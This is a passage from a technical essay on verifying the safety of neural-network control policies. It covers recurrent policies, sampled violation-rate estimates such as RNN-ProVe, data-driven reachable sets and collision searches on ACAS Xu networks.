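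For three of those proofs, the inward search succeeded at depth 1. The search can't have started from every position the cart might occupy, because the observed positions extend to 4.8 units from the centre, and a cart standing there does not come within 1 unit of it in one step. It presumably started from a narrower set, in which case the proofs establish less about unusual starting states than an inward proof normally would.

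The results for a policy with one layer of 32 units are harder to interpret. At the 4.5-degree limit, the outward search found an invariant in 41 seconds. That invariant should also work for the other three limits, because a pole that never exceeds 4.5 degrees never exceeds them either. Yet the runs at 6 and 18 degrees timed out, and the run at 9 degrees ended after about 7,570 seconds with no invariant reported.

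The Lunar Lander experiment compares the speed of the exact methods. The policy has two layers of 32 units and controls a spacecraft's engines in wind. The requirement is that the spacecraft's tilt stays below a limit at a particular time step. The table gives the range of runtimes in seconds across three limits.

| Time step | Unrolling (2019) | Hidden state as a variable (2023) | The same with bound propagation (2025) |
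| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timed out | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At step 5, the newest method is about 150 times as fast as unrolling. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti say it is around ten times as fast as the 2023 method at larger time steps, but in their figures it is about four times as fast at step 10 and has a smaller advantage at steps 8 and 9. Bound propagation alone settled 7 of the 30 cases, all within the first three steps.

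These runs cover very little time. The standard version of Lunar Lander simulates 50 steps per second, so ten steps last a fifth of a second. The newest method's runtime rose about tenfold between steps 5 and 10. In another experiment, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The Pendulum task instead requires the policy to eventually swing the pendulum up to a given height. To disprove this, the program searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the height, because such a run can repeat forever. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases. With the exact encoding, the cases took 32 to 183 seconds for a policy with 10 units and about 2,150 to 6,900 seconds for one with 20 units. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, one case took about 8,600 seconds and the other three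 timed out.

The published pseudocode for this search can report a loop where none exists, because it checks only whether the sets of states at two different times overlap, and the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose one run starts at state a, moves to b and then reaches the target, while another run starts at b. State b is then in the sets for steps 0 and 1, although both runs reach the target. The Pendulum starts from an uncertain position, so the negative results for it are reliable only if the program used in the experiments also checked that both visits to a state belonged to the same run.

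### Replacing the policy with a simpler one

Another approach is to turn the policy into something small enough for older verification tools. In 2021, Carr, Jansen and Topcu extracted a finite-state controller from a trained recurrent network:

1. Group the network's hidden states into a limited number of memory states.
2. Build a table that gives an action and the next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation.
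3. Combine the table with a finite model of the environment. This produces a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another.
4. Use a standard model checker to calculate whether the chain meets the requirement.

The problem now resembles the sixteen-state example, where we could list the reachable states by following the updates. If the requirement fails, the model checker identifies the states critical to the failure. Carr, Jansen and Topcu use this information either to allow more memory states or to retrain the network on the difficult situations.

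However, the proof covers only the table. Two hidden states in the same group may lead the original network to different actions, while the table allows only one, so the network can be unsafe even if the table is safe. The simplest solution is to accept any loss of performance and deploy the table instead of the network, so that the proof covers the deployed policy.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) simplifies the combined system and leaves the policy as it is. It builds on predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced for software in 1997. The verifier chooses a few true-or-false statements about the state, such as x + y ≤ 1, and groups states for which the same statements are true. It then draws an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first leads to a state in the second.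 If no path of arrows leads from the start to a violation, the system is safe.

Ordinary predicate abstraction draws an arrow for every action the environment allows. Vinzent and colleagues draw one only if the policy chooses that action in some state of the group, so the analysis concerns what this policy can reach. A path through the groups may still be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it. If we treat the robot's memory as part of the state, the group "at the top of the stairs" contains states with m = 1, in which the policy moves forward, so an arrow leads down the stairs. The verifier detects that this path is spurious and adds a statement that separates the two cases, such as "m is above 0.5". It repeats this until it proves safety or finds a violation that can happen. This loop also comes from software verification.

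The 2026 work extends the method to environments with chance events, where the probability of reaching an unsafe state must stay below a limit. A counterexample is then a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. The verifier must also check that these paths can all start from the same state, because the probabilities of paths that require different starting states can't be added together. In experiments, the method found informative upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure, while existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the same problems.

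Vinzent and colleagues cover only feed-forward policies in environments whose variables are whole numbers within fixed limits. Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove safety over an infinite time horizon, but their neural controller also has no memory, so only the environment has a state that changes over time. A recurrent policy would add dozens of real-valued variables whose meaning nobody chose, and useful statements about those are much harder to find than useful statements about positions and speeds.

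### The proof depends on the model

The exact encoding only works if the network and the environment are piecewise linear, meaning their functions consist of straight pieces. ReLU networks satisfy this condition. GRUs, including those in Marzari and Marchesini's experiments, don't, because they use smooth curves and multiply variables together. The motion of a pole or pendulum involves sines and cosines, which Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti replace with piecewise linear approximations, so their proofs apply to the approximated system.

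Akintunde and colleagues approximate the pendulum with a separate neural network, and errors in that approximation can affect their results. For a limit of π/70, about 0.0449 radians, their program returns a run that ends 0.046 radians to the left. This exceeds the limit by only about a thousandth of a radian, so a modelling error of that size could have produced the violation. An equally small error in the other direction could hide a real violation. A verifier can protect against this by adding a guaranteed error margin to every approximation, but then the set it analyses again includes states that the real system never reaches.

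Some errors in the model are false assumptions rather than imprecision. If the model of the building assumes that the robot always records its turns correctly, but the real robot sometimes records the wrong one, the proof excludes the memory values that cause the accident.

The model also has to predict what the policy observes. This is fairly easy for a pendulum, whose policy receives an angle and a speed. For the robot, the model would have to predict the camera image at every position in the building, in every light, and developers rarely have equations for that.

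## Estimating reachable states from the policy's own runs

Developers who can't write equations for what a camera will see can still run the policy, in a simulator or in the building itself, and record its hidden states. RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini, May 2026) uses such recordings to estimate which hidden states are reachable. It produces a violation rate with a margin of error instead of a proof.

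Marzari and Marchesini don't expect tighter bounds to rid boxes of unreachable hidden states, because whether a state is reachable depends on how its values combine.

Even with a perfect description of the reachable set, an exact method would still have to measure how much of it violates the rule. To show how hard this is, Marzari and Marchesini consider one time step with a fixed observation, where the hidden state is the input to a feed-forward network. For any logical formula, one can build a network whose output is positive exactly when the input encodes a solution, so measuring regions of the input space is at least as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Problems this hard are called #P-hard, and computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient algorithm for them.

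Exact methods can be slow even on small networks. One took 216 seconds on the 4×4 grid, where the policy has 4 hidden units, and 1,051 seconds on the 8×8 grid with 8 units. On the 16×16 grid with 12 units, it hadn't finished after 45 minutes. All three runs used RNN-ProVe's estimate of the reachable set, so the exact method didn't have to work out which states are reachable. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds on each grid once its classifier was trained. Marzari and colleagues report a similar gap for policies without memory. On a collision-avoidance benchmark for aircraft, listing all unsafe inputs exactly took 6,352 seconds, while an earlier sampling method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

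A yes-or-no answer also hides how often a policy fails. The answer is "unsafe" both for a policy that fails in one reachable state out of a million and for one that fails in half of them. With a failure rate for each situation, developers can see where to collect more data or retrain. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues urge the field to reason about reachable histories and to accept probabilistic guarantees where worst-case analysis is intractable. The two researchers who wrote RNN-ProVe also co-wrote the survey, so it isn't independent support for their position.

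### From "does it fail?" to "how much of the set fails?"

Write H* for the set of reachable hidden states in the situation being checked. The yes-or-no question is whether f(h, o) ≤ 0 for at least one h in H*. The quantitative version collects all the violating states in a set,

Γ = {h in H* : f(h, o) ≤ 0}

and asks how large Γ is. Because computing this exactly is so hard, Marzari and Marchesini settle for an approximate answer. The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate must be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

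RNN-ProVe produces the estimate as follows:

1. While the policy trains, record pairs (s, h), where s is the true state of the environment and h is the policy's hidden state at that moment. The training uses an exploration method that encourages varied actions, so the recordings cover more than the policy's favourite routes.
2. Train the feasibility classifier on these recordings. Given a pair (s, h), it outputs 1 if it judges that the policy could have h in memory at s, and 0 otherwise.
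3. Choose a situation s to check, and draw hidden states at random from the whole range of possible ones.
4. Keep only those that the classifier accepts for s.
5. Run the policy on each accepted hidden state, together with the observation o that the agent receives at s.
6. Report the share of accepted states in which the policy breaks the rule.

The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its input is the true state s because the observation is often ambiguous. The delivery robot's camera shows the same image in both corridors, but the simulator's state specifies which one the robot is in. The recordings would therefore contain pairs such as (top of the stairs, m = 0) and (east corridor, m = 1). Suppose the classifier learns to accept values of m up to 0.05 at the top of the stairs. Out of 10,000 random values between 0 and 1, it keeps about 500. The robot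 turns back for all of them, so the violation rate from RNN-ProVe is 0%, compared with 50% from the unrestricted check. Marzari and Marchesini also ran their experiments without the classifier, which raised the violation rate on all three grids.

With discrete observations and runs of limited length, there are only finitely many histories and so finitely many reachable hidden states. A random draw from a continuous box will almost never hit one exactly, so the classifier must also accept states close to the recorded ones to keep any candidates. The method assumes that the policy behaves similarly at those nearby states.

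Exploration also widens the set. Marzari and Marchesini want the recordings to include poor decisions as well as good ones, as long as those decisions can actually occur. This makes sense if noise may push the agent off its usual route, but the finished policy might never make some of those decisions. Recordings from early in training were also made before the policy reached its final weights.

### The margin of error

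The result can be wrong because the classifier accepts the wrong states or because the sample happens to be unrepresentative. Marzari and Marchesini divide the permitted error and the permitted failure probability between these two sources:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

δ = δ_clf + δ_ver

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on M recorded pairs not used to train it. ε_clf allows for the uncertainty in estimating the classifier's overall error rate from those M pairs. The last term, ε_ver, covers the sampling error from testing the policy on N accepted hidden states.

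Both sample sizes come from Hoeffding's inequality. If we average n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with a total error of 5 percentage points and a confidence of 99.9%. The classifier is 99% accurate, which uses up 0.01 of the 0.05. They split the remaining 0.04 equally, so ε_clf and ε_ver are 0.02 each, and they give each part a failure probability of 0.0005. The required number is then

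ln(2/0.0005) / (2 · 0.02²) = ln(4000) / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368

The paper gives 10,362. It also writes ln(2000) where ln(4000) belongs, which would lead to about 9,500, but the final figure is nearly right.

The developers need 10,368 held-out pairs to assess the classifier and the same number of accepted hidden states to assess the policy. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the random candidates, so getting that many accepted states would require about 82,000 draws. The main advantage of sampling is that the required number doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so a policy with 32 units needs as many accepted states as one with 4.

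More samples reduce ε_clf and ε_ver but don't change ê, so the margin can't fall below one percentage point with this classifier. The theorem also assumes that a 1% classifier error changes the violation rate by at most about one percentage point, which isn't true in general.

### Teams of agents

RNN-ProVe also covers cooperating agents that each act on their own observation and memory. Each agent i has its own policy, reachable set H_i* and function f_i. The team violates the rule if f_i(h_i, o_i) ≤ 0 for some agent i and some h_i in H_i*. The verifier can check the agents separately and in parallel, and the worst agent determines the team's result.

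In the test task, two agents have to push a large box to a goal. Neither can move it alone, and each sees only the cell directly in front of it. The rule is that both must choose to push when they stand in front of the box. If one doesn't, the push fails, so it is reasonable to call the team unsafe if either agent has a violating state.

The worst agent's result is less informative when it is a rate. If one agent fails to push in 2% of cases and the other in 1%, the worst agent's rate is 2%, but the team's is between 2% and 3%, depending on how often both agents fail at once. Checking the agents separately doesn't give the exact figure because it doesn't record which memories the two agents have at the same time.

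Some rules can't be split between agents. For example, two robots may each be allowed to go through a narrow door, but not at the same time. Neither robot's action is forbidden by itself, so checking one robot alone can't detect a violation. Marzari and colleagues don't establish when separate checks are enough to guarantee that a team is safe.

### Discrete settings and rare violations

Marzari and Marchesini restrict RNN-ProVe to environments with discrete states, actions and observations, although the hidden state is continuous. To use it on a robot with a camera, developers would first have to divide the possible situations into a finite number of cases. For continuous environments, Marzari and Marchesini also suggest using conservative over-approximations of the hidden states, but these could bring back some of the unreachable ones that the classifier was meant to remove.

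For very small problems, they recommend listing the reachable states directly, as in the sixteen-state example.

Estimating the rate of rare violations is a more serious problem. The required sample size grows with 1/ε², so reducing the error ε from 0.02 to 0.0001 would raise the sample size from 10,368 to about 415 million. Marzari and Marchesini attribute this to the difficulty of the counting problem. I think much of it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that the observed rate is close to zero.

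*CORE-RL* (2026) estimates a policy's failure probability from whole episodes, with no access to the hidden state, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper end is the highest failure probability at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. If all n episodes succeed, it is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = δ/2, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The common textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, shrinks to a single point at zero in this case, as if the policy could never fail.

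The same calculation would work for the sampling step of RNN-ProVe. If none of the 10,368 accepted states violated the rule, the upper limit would be about 0.08% instead of 2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 83,000 accepted states without a violation, far fewer than 415 million. The calculation would not reduce the classifier's error, which would then be by far the largest part of the margin.

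The two percentages also measure different things. *CORE-RL* counts episodes, so a hidden state that the policy enters on every run counts more than one it enters once in a thousand runs. RNN-ProVe draws hidden states evenly from the whole range, so both count about the same if the classifier accepts equally large regions around them. Counting episodes is a more direct way to estimate how often the robot will fall down the stairs. RNN-ProVe is better at finding weaknesses in hidden states that ordinary runs seldom produce, provided the recordings include those states.

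### Other ways to learn a reachable set from samples

Control engineers have long estimated reachable sets from samples, mostly for physical states such as positions and speeds. Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo*, also use a classifier to predict whether a state is in the reachable set. The classifier estimates its uncertainty at every point, and the method takes the next sample where a mistake is most likely, usually near the edge of the set. They tested the method by estimating which starting conditions make two braking cars collide. This problem can be solved exactly, and with both 50 and 200 samples their method came closer to the true boundary than random sampling did. But they had no probabilistic guarantee for the classifier.

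Their second method does have one. It draws the smallest box around m sampled end states, and the box misses at most a share ε of future end states, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2n/ε) · ln(2n/δ)

where n is the number of dimensions. The factor 2n is the number of faces of the box. The proof allows each face to cut off a probability of ε/2n and calculates how many samples make it unlikely that any face cuts off more. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, a model with 18 dimensions of a powered leg brace that helps people stand up needed 7,554 samples. By the same formula, a hidden state with 32 units would need about 14,200. However, the result is again a box, with all the impossible combinations inside it.

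Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neurons inside an Audi network that uses camera images to suggest where the car should go next. They recorded the values of neurons near the output on the training images, enclosed those values in a simple shape and tried to prove safety for every point in it. Recording only each neuron's range often made the shape much too large, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. For the two units that copied one sensor reading, that difference is always 0, which rules out the impossible state (0, 1).

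With this method, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but not that it never suggests going straight there. Both properties depend on recognising a bend to the right, which they left to a second network that reads the same neurons. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the neurons near the output no longer contained that information. The training images can't cover everything, so a proof comes with a monitor that raises a warning if the neurons' values leave the shape while the car is driving.

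Developers can test any such estimate on fresh runs, however they obtained it. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, fit a set to one group of runs and count how many runs in a second group end outside it. If none of M fresh runs ends outside the set, the probability that a future run will do so is at most ln(1/β)/M, with confidence 1 − β. In one test on a chaotic oscillator, with 1,500 runs in each group and a β of one in a billion, the bound was 1.8% and the calculation took 10 to 15 seconds. An older method that used all 3,000 runs to fit the set took about 22 minutes and gave a bound of 3.5%.

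A verifier could combine this with a proof. Suppose developers fit a set to the hidden states with which the delivery robot arrives at the stairs, and fresh runs show that at most 1.8% of arrivals are outside it. If the verifier then proves that the policy turns back for every hidden state in the set, at most 1.8% of arrivals can lead to a fall. The proof can use a loose over-approximation, and the method doesn't require a classifier to be right about individual states.

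Removing the remaining 1.8% by sampling alone would take an extremely large number of samples. Dietrich and colleagues show that certainty requires about (L/γ)^d samples, where d is the number of dimensions, L is the limit on how quickly the relevant function can change, and γ is the tolerated error. If L/γ is 10, a 12-dimensional state would require a trillion samples.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares fresh-run testing with two other popular techniques and finds that their guarantees are closely related. All three assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Hidden states from one run don't satisfy this, because each is calculated from the one before. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis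 and Chong, 2026) avoids the problem by treating a whole run as one sample and estimating the sets for all time steps together. Its guarantee limits the probability that a new run falls outside the estimated set at any step. A thousand runs of 50 steps therefore count as a thousand samples, although they contain 50,000 recorded states.

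## How far the verdict moves

Marzari and Marchesini estimated the violation rate of their navigation policies over all possible hidden states, then over only those that the feasibility classifier accepts. The rate fell on all three grids, but by very different amounts, and the policies were still unsafe on two of them.

### The same policies with and without the classifier

For each grid, they independently trained ten policies. A violation is a move that leads to a collision with an obstacle. Both checks started from a million random hidden states. The unrestricted check ran the policy on all of them, and RNN-ProVe ran it on only the 110,000 to 127,000 that the classifier accepted. The rates below are averages, and the margins hold with 99% confidence.

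| Grid | Violation rate, all hidden states | Violation rate, accepted states | Margin for accepted states (percentage points) | Rate falls by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 | 17 |
| 8×8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 16×16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 | 6 |

The factors differ by more than the margins can explain. If the margins are accurate, the factor is at least 10 on the 4×4 grid and at most about 1.7 on the 8×8 grid. So no standard correction would turn an unrestricted rate into a realistic one. Dividing the unrestricted 8×8 rate by 17 would give about 1.3%, a tenth of the rate RNN-ProVe found.

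Counting only accepted states also reverses the ranking. The 4×4 policies are slightly worse than the 8×8 ones by the unrestricted rates, but among accepted states the 8×8 policies violate the rule more than nine times as often. A developer who relied on the unrestricted rates and had time to retrain only one set would mistakenly choose the 4×4 policies.

If the classifier is right, about 93% of the violations on the 8×8 grid are spurious. The unrestricted check finds about 212,000 violating states in a million, and the classifier accepts only about 14,700 of them. The violation rate falls by a factor of only 1.6 because the classifier also rejects about 88% of the harmless states. On the other two grids, it rejects 98% and 99% of the violations.

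On the 4×4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also determine exactly which hidden states are reachable. An exact calculation gave a violation rate of 1.44% over that set and 1.43% over the classifier's set, so the large drop from 23.87% is not an artefact of the classifier or the sampling. On the 8×8 grid, the exact method gave 13.01%, but it used the classifier's set, so this result confirms only the sampling.

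A cell-by-cell map of the violation rate on the 8×8 grid showed that violations were concentrated in particular places near obstacles. The policies' average reward, the usual measure of success in training, had not revealed them.

### Do any policies turn out to be safe?

The lower end of the margin is 0.4% on the 4×4 grid and 12.3% on the 8×8 grid. Some violations remain among the reachable states, and the yes-or-no verdict is therefore "unsafe" with or without the classifier. But these figures are averages over ten policies, so an individual policy may have no violations.

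The 16×16 result is less clear, because the margin of 2.61 points is larger than the estimate of 0.79%. About a thousand accepted hidden states violated the rule, but all of them could be states that the classifier should have rejected. More sampling can't rule this out, because the classifier's measured error alone contributes 1.64 points to the margin. The rate still clearly fell, since even the upper end of the margin, 3.4%, is below 4.94%.

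None of the three grids therefore contains a clear case of a verdict changing from "unsafe" to "safe". The closest case is the small network whose output is always zero, where exact analysis replaced an "unknown" verdict with a proof.

As on the 16×16 grid, the true violation rates in the box-pushing task could be zero, because the margins are larger than the estimates. The estimated rate is 1.18%, with a margin of 1.76 points, on a 10×10 grid where each agent has 16 hidden units. On a 20×20 grid with 32 units, it is 1.73%, with a margin of 2.12 points. Marzari and Marchesini didn't run the unrestricted check on this task, so we can't tell how much the classifier changed the result. Both runs took less than 0.05 seconds. Increasing the number of random draws from 100,000 to a million only doubled the number of accepted states, when independent draws should have produced about ten times as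 many.

### Safe decisions and safe runs

All these rates are for single decisions. That is reasonable on a grid, where moving into an obstacle is itself the collision, so a policy that never makes a forbidden move in any situation it can reach never hits anything. In the air, a decision may cause a collision a minute later, even if no single advisory looks wrong.

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Every second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looks up each advisory in tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore approximated an early version of the tables with 45 small neural networks, which need about 3 megabytes. The controller stores its previous advisory and uses it, together with the time until the two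 aircraft lose vertical separation, to select the next network. This memory has only five possible values, but it makes each decision depend on the one before.

Most verification work on these networks has checked single decisions. A typical rule requires the system to command a turn if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. The annual competition for neural network verifiers still uses ten such rules in 186 test cases, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these rules "only sanity checks".

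Written out, the two requirements look quite different. Let s be the whole situation, including the previous advisory, let π(s) be the controller's next advisory, and let g be the function that gives the situation one second later. A check of single decisions proves that

π(s) ∈ A(s) for every s in some set X

where A(s) contains the advisories that the rule allows. Safety over a whole run means that

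s_t is not a collision, for every valid start s_0 and every t, where s_{t+1} = g(s_t, π(s_t))

The first statement implies the second only if the allowed advisories, taken one after another, really do keep the aircraft apart.

Julian and Kochenderfer describe how a series of sensible advisories can end in a collision. Their simplified system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and they assume the pilot reacts up to three seconds late. If another aircraft is slightly above, the system advises descending. But the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb, and rises past the other aircraft. The system may then reverse and advise climbing. If this keeps happening, the two aircraft can stay at nearly the same height until they collide. Preventing the system from reversing more than once removed these collisions from the analysis.

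### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions under all the conditions they were designed for. Their search starts with the collisions and works back in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were flying at the same altitude. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.
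2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a given advisory, the equations of motion are linear and reversible, so this calculation is exact.
3. Go through the five advisories that the controller could have had in memory at that moment. For each one, run the corresponding network and keep only the situations in which it gives the advisory that leads towards the collision.
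4. Repeat from the situations that are left. If none are left, the controller can't reach that collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a valid start, because the system doesn't become active until they are closer than that.

The third step removes combinations of position and memory that the controller would never produce. A network cannot be run on every point of a continuous set, so Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings it receives, which leaves a finite number of different inputs in each set. The method works for a network of any size or design because the verifier only has to run it.

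However, rounding slightly changes the controller, so when the search finds a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft don't collide in the replay, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded controller or a collision in the original one.

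The analysis assumes perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A real system would face harder conditions, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks. A proof of safety would be weaker evidence in their favour, partly because the analysis checks for collisions only once a second.

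### What the search found

The first attempt divided the collisions into 1,267,200 sets. It usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and replays showed that the original networks had collisions too.

In one encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The controller commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow, and the aircraft end up 309 feet apart. This counts as a collision, even though the controller's behavior would satisfy a rule about single decisions. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer detection range might help, though this would probably require retraining.

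In another encounter, the controller causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and is already moving out of its path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both kept flying straight. But when the intruder is still more than ten miles away, the controller orders a weak right turn, and it keeps turning the ownship to the right until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Developers often judge such systems by comparing how many simulated collisions occur with and without them. A controller can do well on that measure and still cause collisions like this one.

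A third collision happens after 159 seconds of flight, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before impact, the controller switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. At that moment, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

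Random testing finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters, so a single batch would most likely contain none. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any simulated collision, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

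Checking a smaller set of situations can't add violations as long as the requirement stays the same. The check of reachable situations found violations that the broader check didn't because the requirement changed from a rule about one advisory to the absence of collisions over a whole encounter. The backward search starts with every possible collision and only discards those that no valid start leads to.

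### Where proofs succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This time the proof succeeded, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. It covers less than a fifth of the intended speed range, which starts at 100 feet per second, and it applies only to the rounded controller. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system, at 964. The aircraft ended 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot collision limit.

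Other proofs for whole encounters cover even narrower conditions. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a simplified horizontal system safe with the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. They divided the situations into 74 million cells and used 227 hours of processor time to find which advisories the networks could give in each cell. Bak and Tran analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded controller safe in about a minute. The same networks can be safe at one pair of speeds and unsafe at another because the speeds determine which situations the aircraft can get into.

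In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) worked forwards from the moment the ownship first detects the intruder. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and the detection range at 8,000 feet, and enclosed the reachable situations in boxes. After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting conditions, but for only about 75% when the intruder came from the front left or front right. Their method doesn't show whether the remaining 9.7% lead to collisions or the boxes were just too large. In the backward search, a replay with the original networks that ends in a collision settles this question.

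All these results concern prototypes or simplified versions, so they don't show whether the current ACAS Xu is safe. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) have since proposed a set of tests for whole encounters with the same networks, so other researchers can compare methods.

### Making a single-decision check cover the whole run

Verifiers can avoid following each encounter through time if they choose the rule for single decisions carefully. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a general strategy that others have already proved safe for all time. The strategy lists which actions are allowed in each situation, and its proof supplies an inductive invariant, Inv. They then check that the network satisfies

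s ∈ Inv ⟹ π(s) ∈ A(s)

where A(s) now contains the actions that the proven strategy allows. Every allowed action keeps the system inside the invariant, and the invariant contains no collisions. If the network passes, a run that starts inside the invariant therefore stays safe forever.

One example is a car following another car. The car may always brake fully, but it may use any other acceleration only if that leaves enough distance to brake later. The network can choose any allowed action, for instance to save energy. The earlier proof covers the difficult reasoning about time, so the verifier only has to examine one decision of the network.

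Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that issue climb and descend advisories, with a separate network for each previous advisory. They considered intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict". The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and the other six failed. In one failure, an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more is followed by one to descend at that rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Each check took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours.

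The two passes are strong results because they have no time limit and apply to the original networks. Teuber and colleagues criticise rounding because it means analysing a substitute for the real controller. But I think the six failures are weaker evidence than Bak and Tran's collisions. The invariant belongs to the general strategy, so it can include combinations of position and previous advisory that the networks never produce. Showing that a failure can happen in use would still require tracing it back to a valid start.

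Developers can also correct the network's individual decisions. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run simplified collision-avoidance networks on every entry of the original lookup table and store the correct advisory wherever a network gets it wrong. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97% of the entries and a small table supplies the rest. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, but it can also repeat any collision that following the original table would cause.

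## Whether an estimated reachable set can be trusted

Marzari and Marchesini estimate the violation rates for the three grids instead of calculating them exactly because of a hardness result, and they use a theorem to get the margins of error. I think the hardness result is correct but narrower than it sounds, and that the theorem doesn't justify the published margins.

### What #P-hardness rules out

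A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". A solution assigns values to the variables so that every clause is true. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check whether a proposed solution is correct. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in #P. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas is #P-hard.

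Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, turn a formula into a neural network whose inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true:

1. Replace "not x" with 1 − x.
2. For a clause with the entries q1, q2 and q3, compute y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the values of y. With m clauses, the sum is m exactly when all of them are true.

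If an output of m counts as a violation, the network has as many violating inputs as the formula has solutions. For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)" is false only for the inputs 000 and 110, so the other six inputs are violations. A program that could quickly count violations for any network could therefore quickly count solutions for any formula.

Marzari and Marchesini apply this to the hidden state of a recurrent policy. But they ask for the volume of the violating states, while the reduction counts single points, which have no volume. The network can also output m at inputs between 0 and 1. In the example, both clauses give 1 when a, b and c are all 0.5.

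Putting a steep ramp in front of each of the n inputs repairs the proof. The network then receives exactly 0 or 1 from each input, except when the input falls in a band of width 1/K around one half. Each solution accounts for almost exactly 1/2^n of the volume, and the bands take up at most n/K in total. If K is larger than n · 2^(n+1), multiplying the violating volume by 2^n and rounding to the nearest integer gives the number of solutions.

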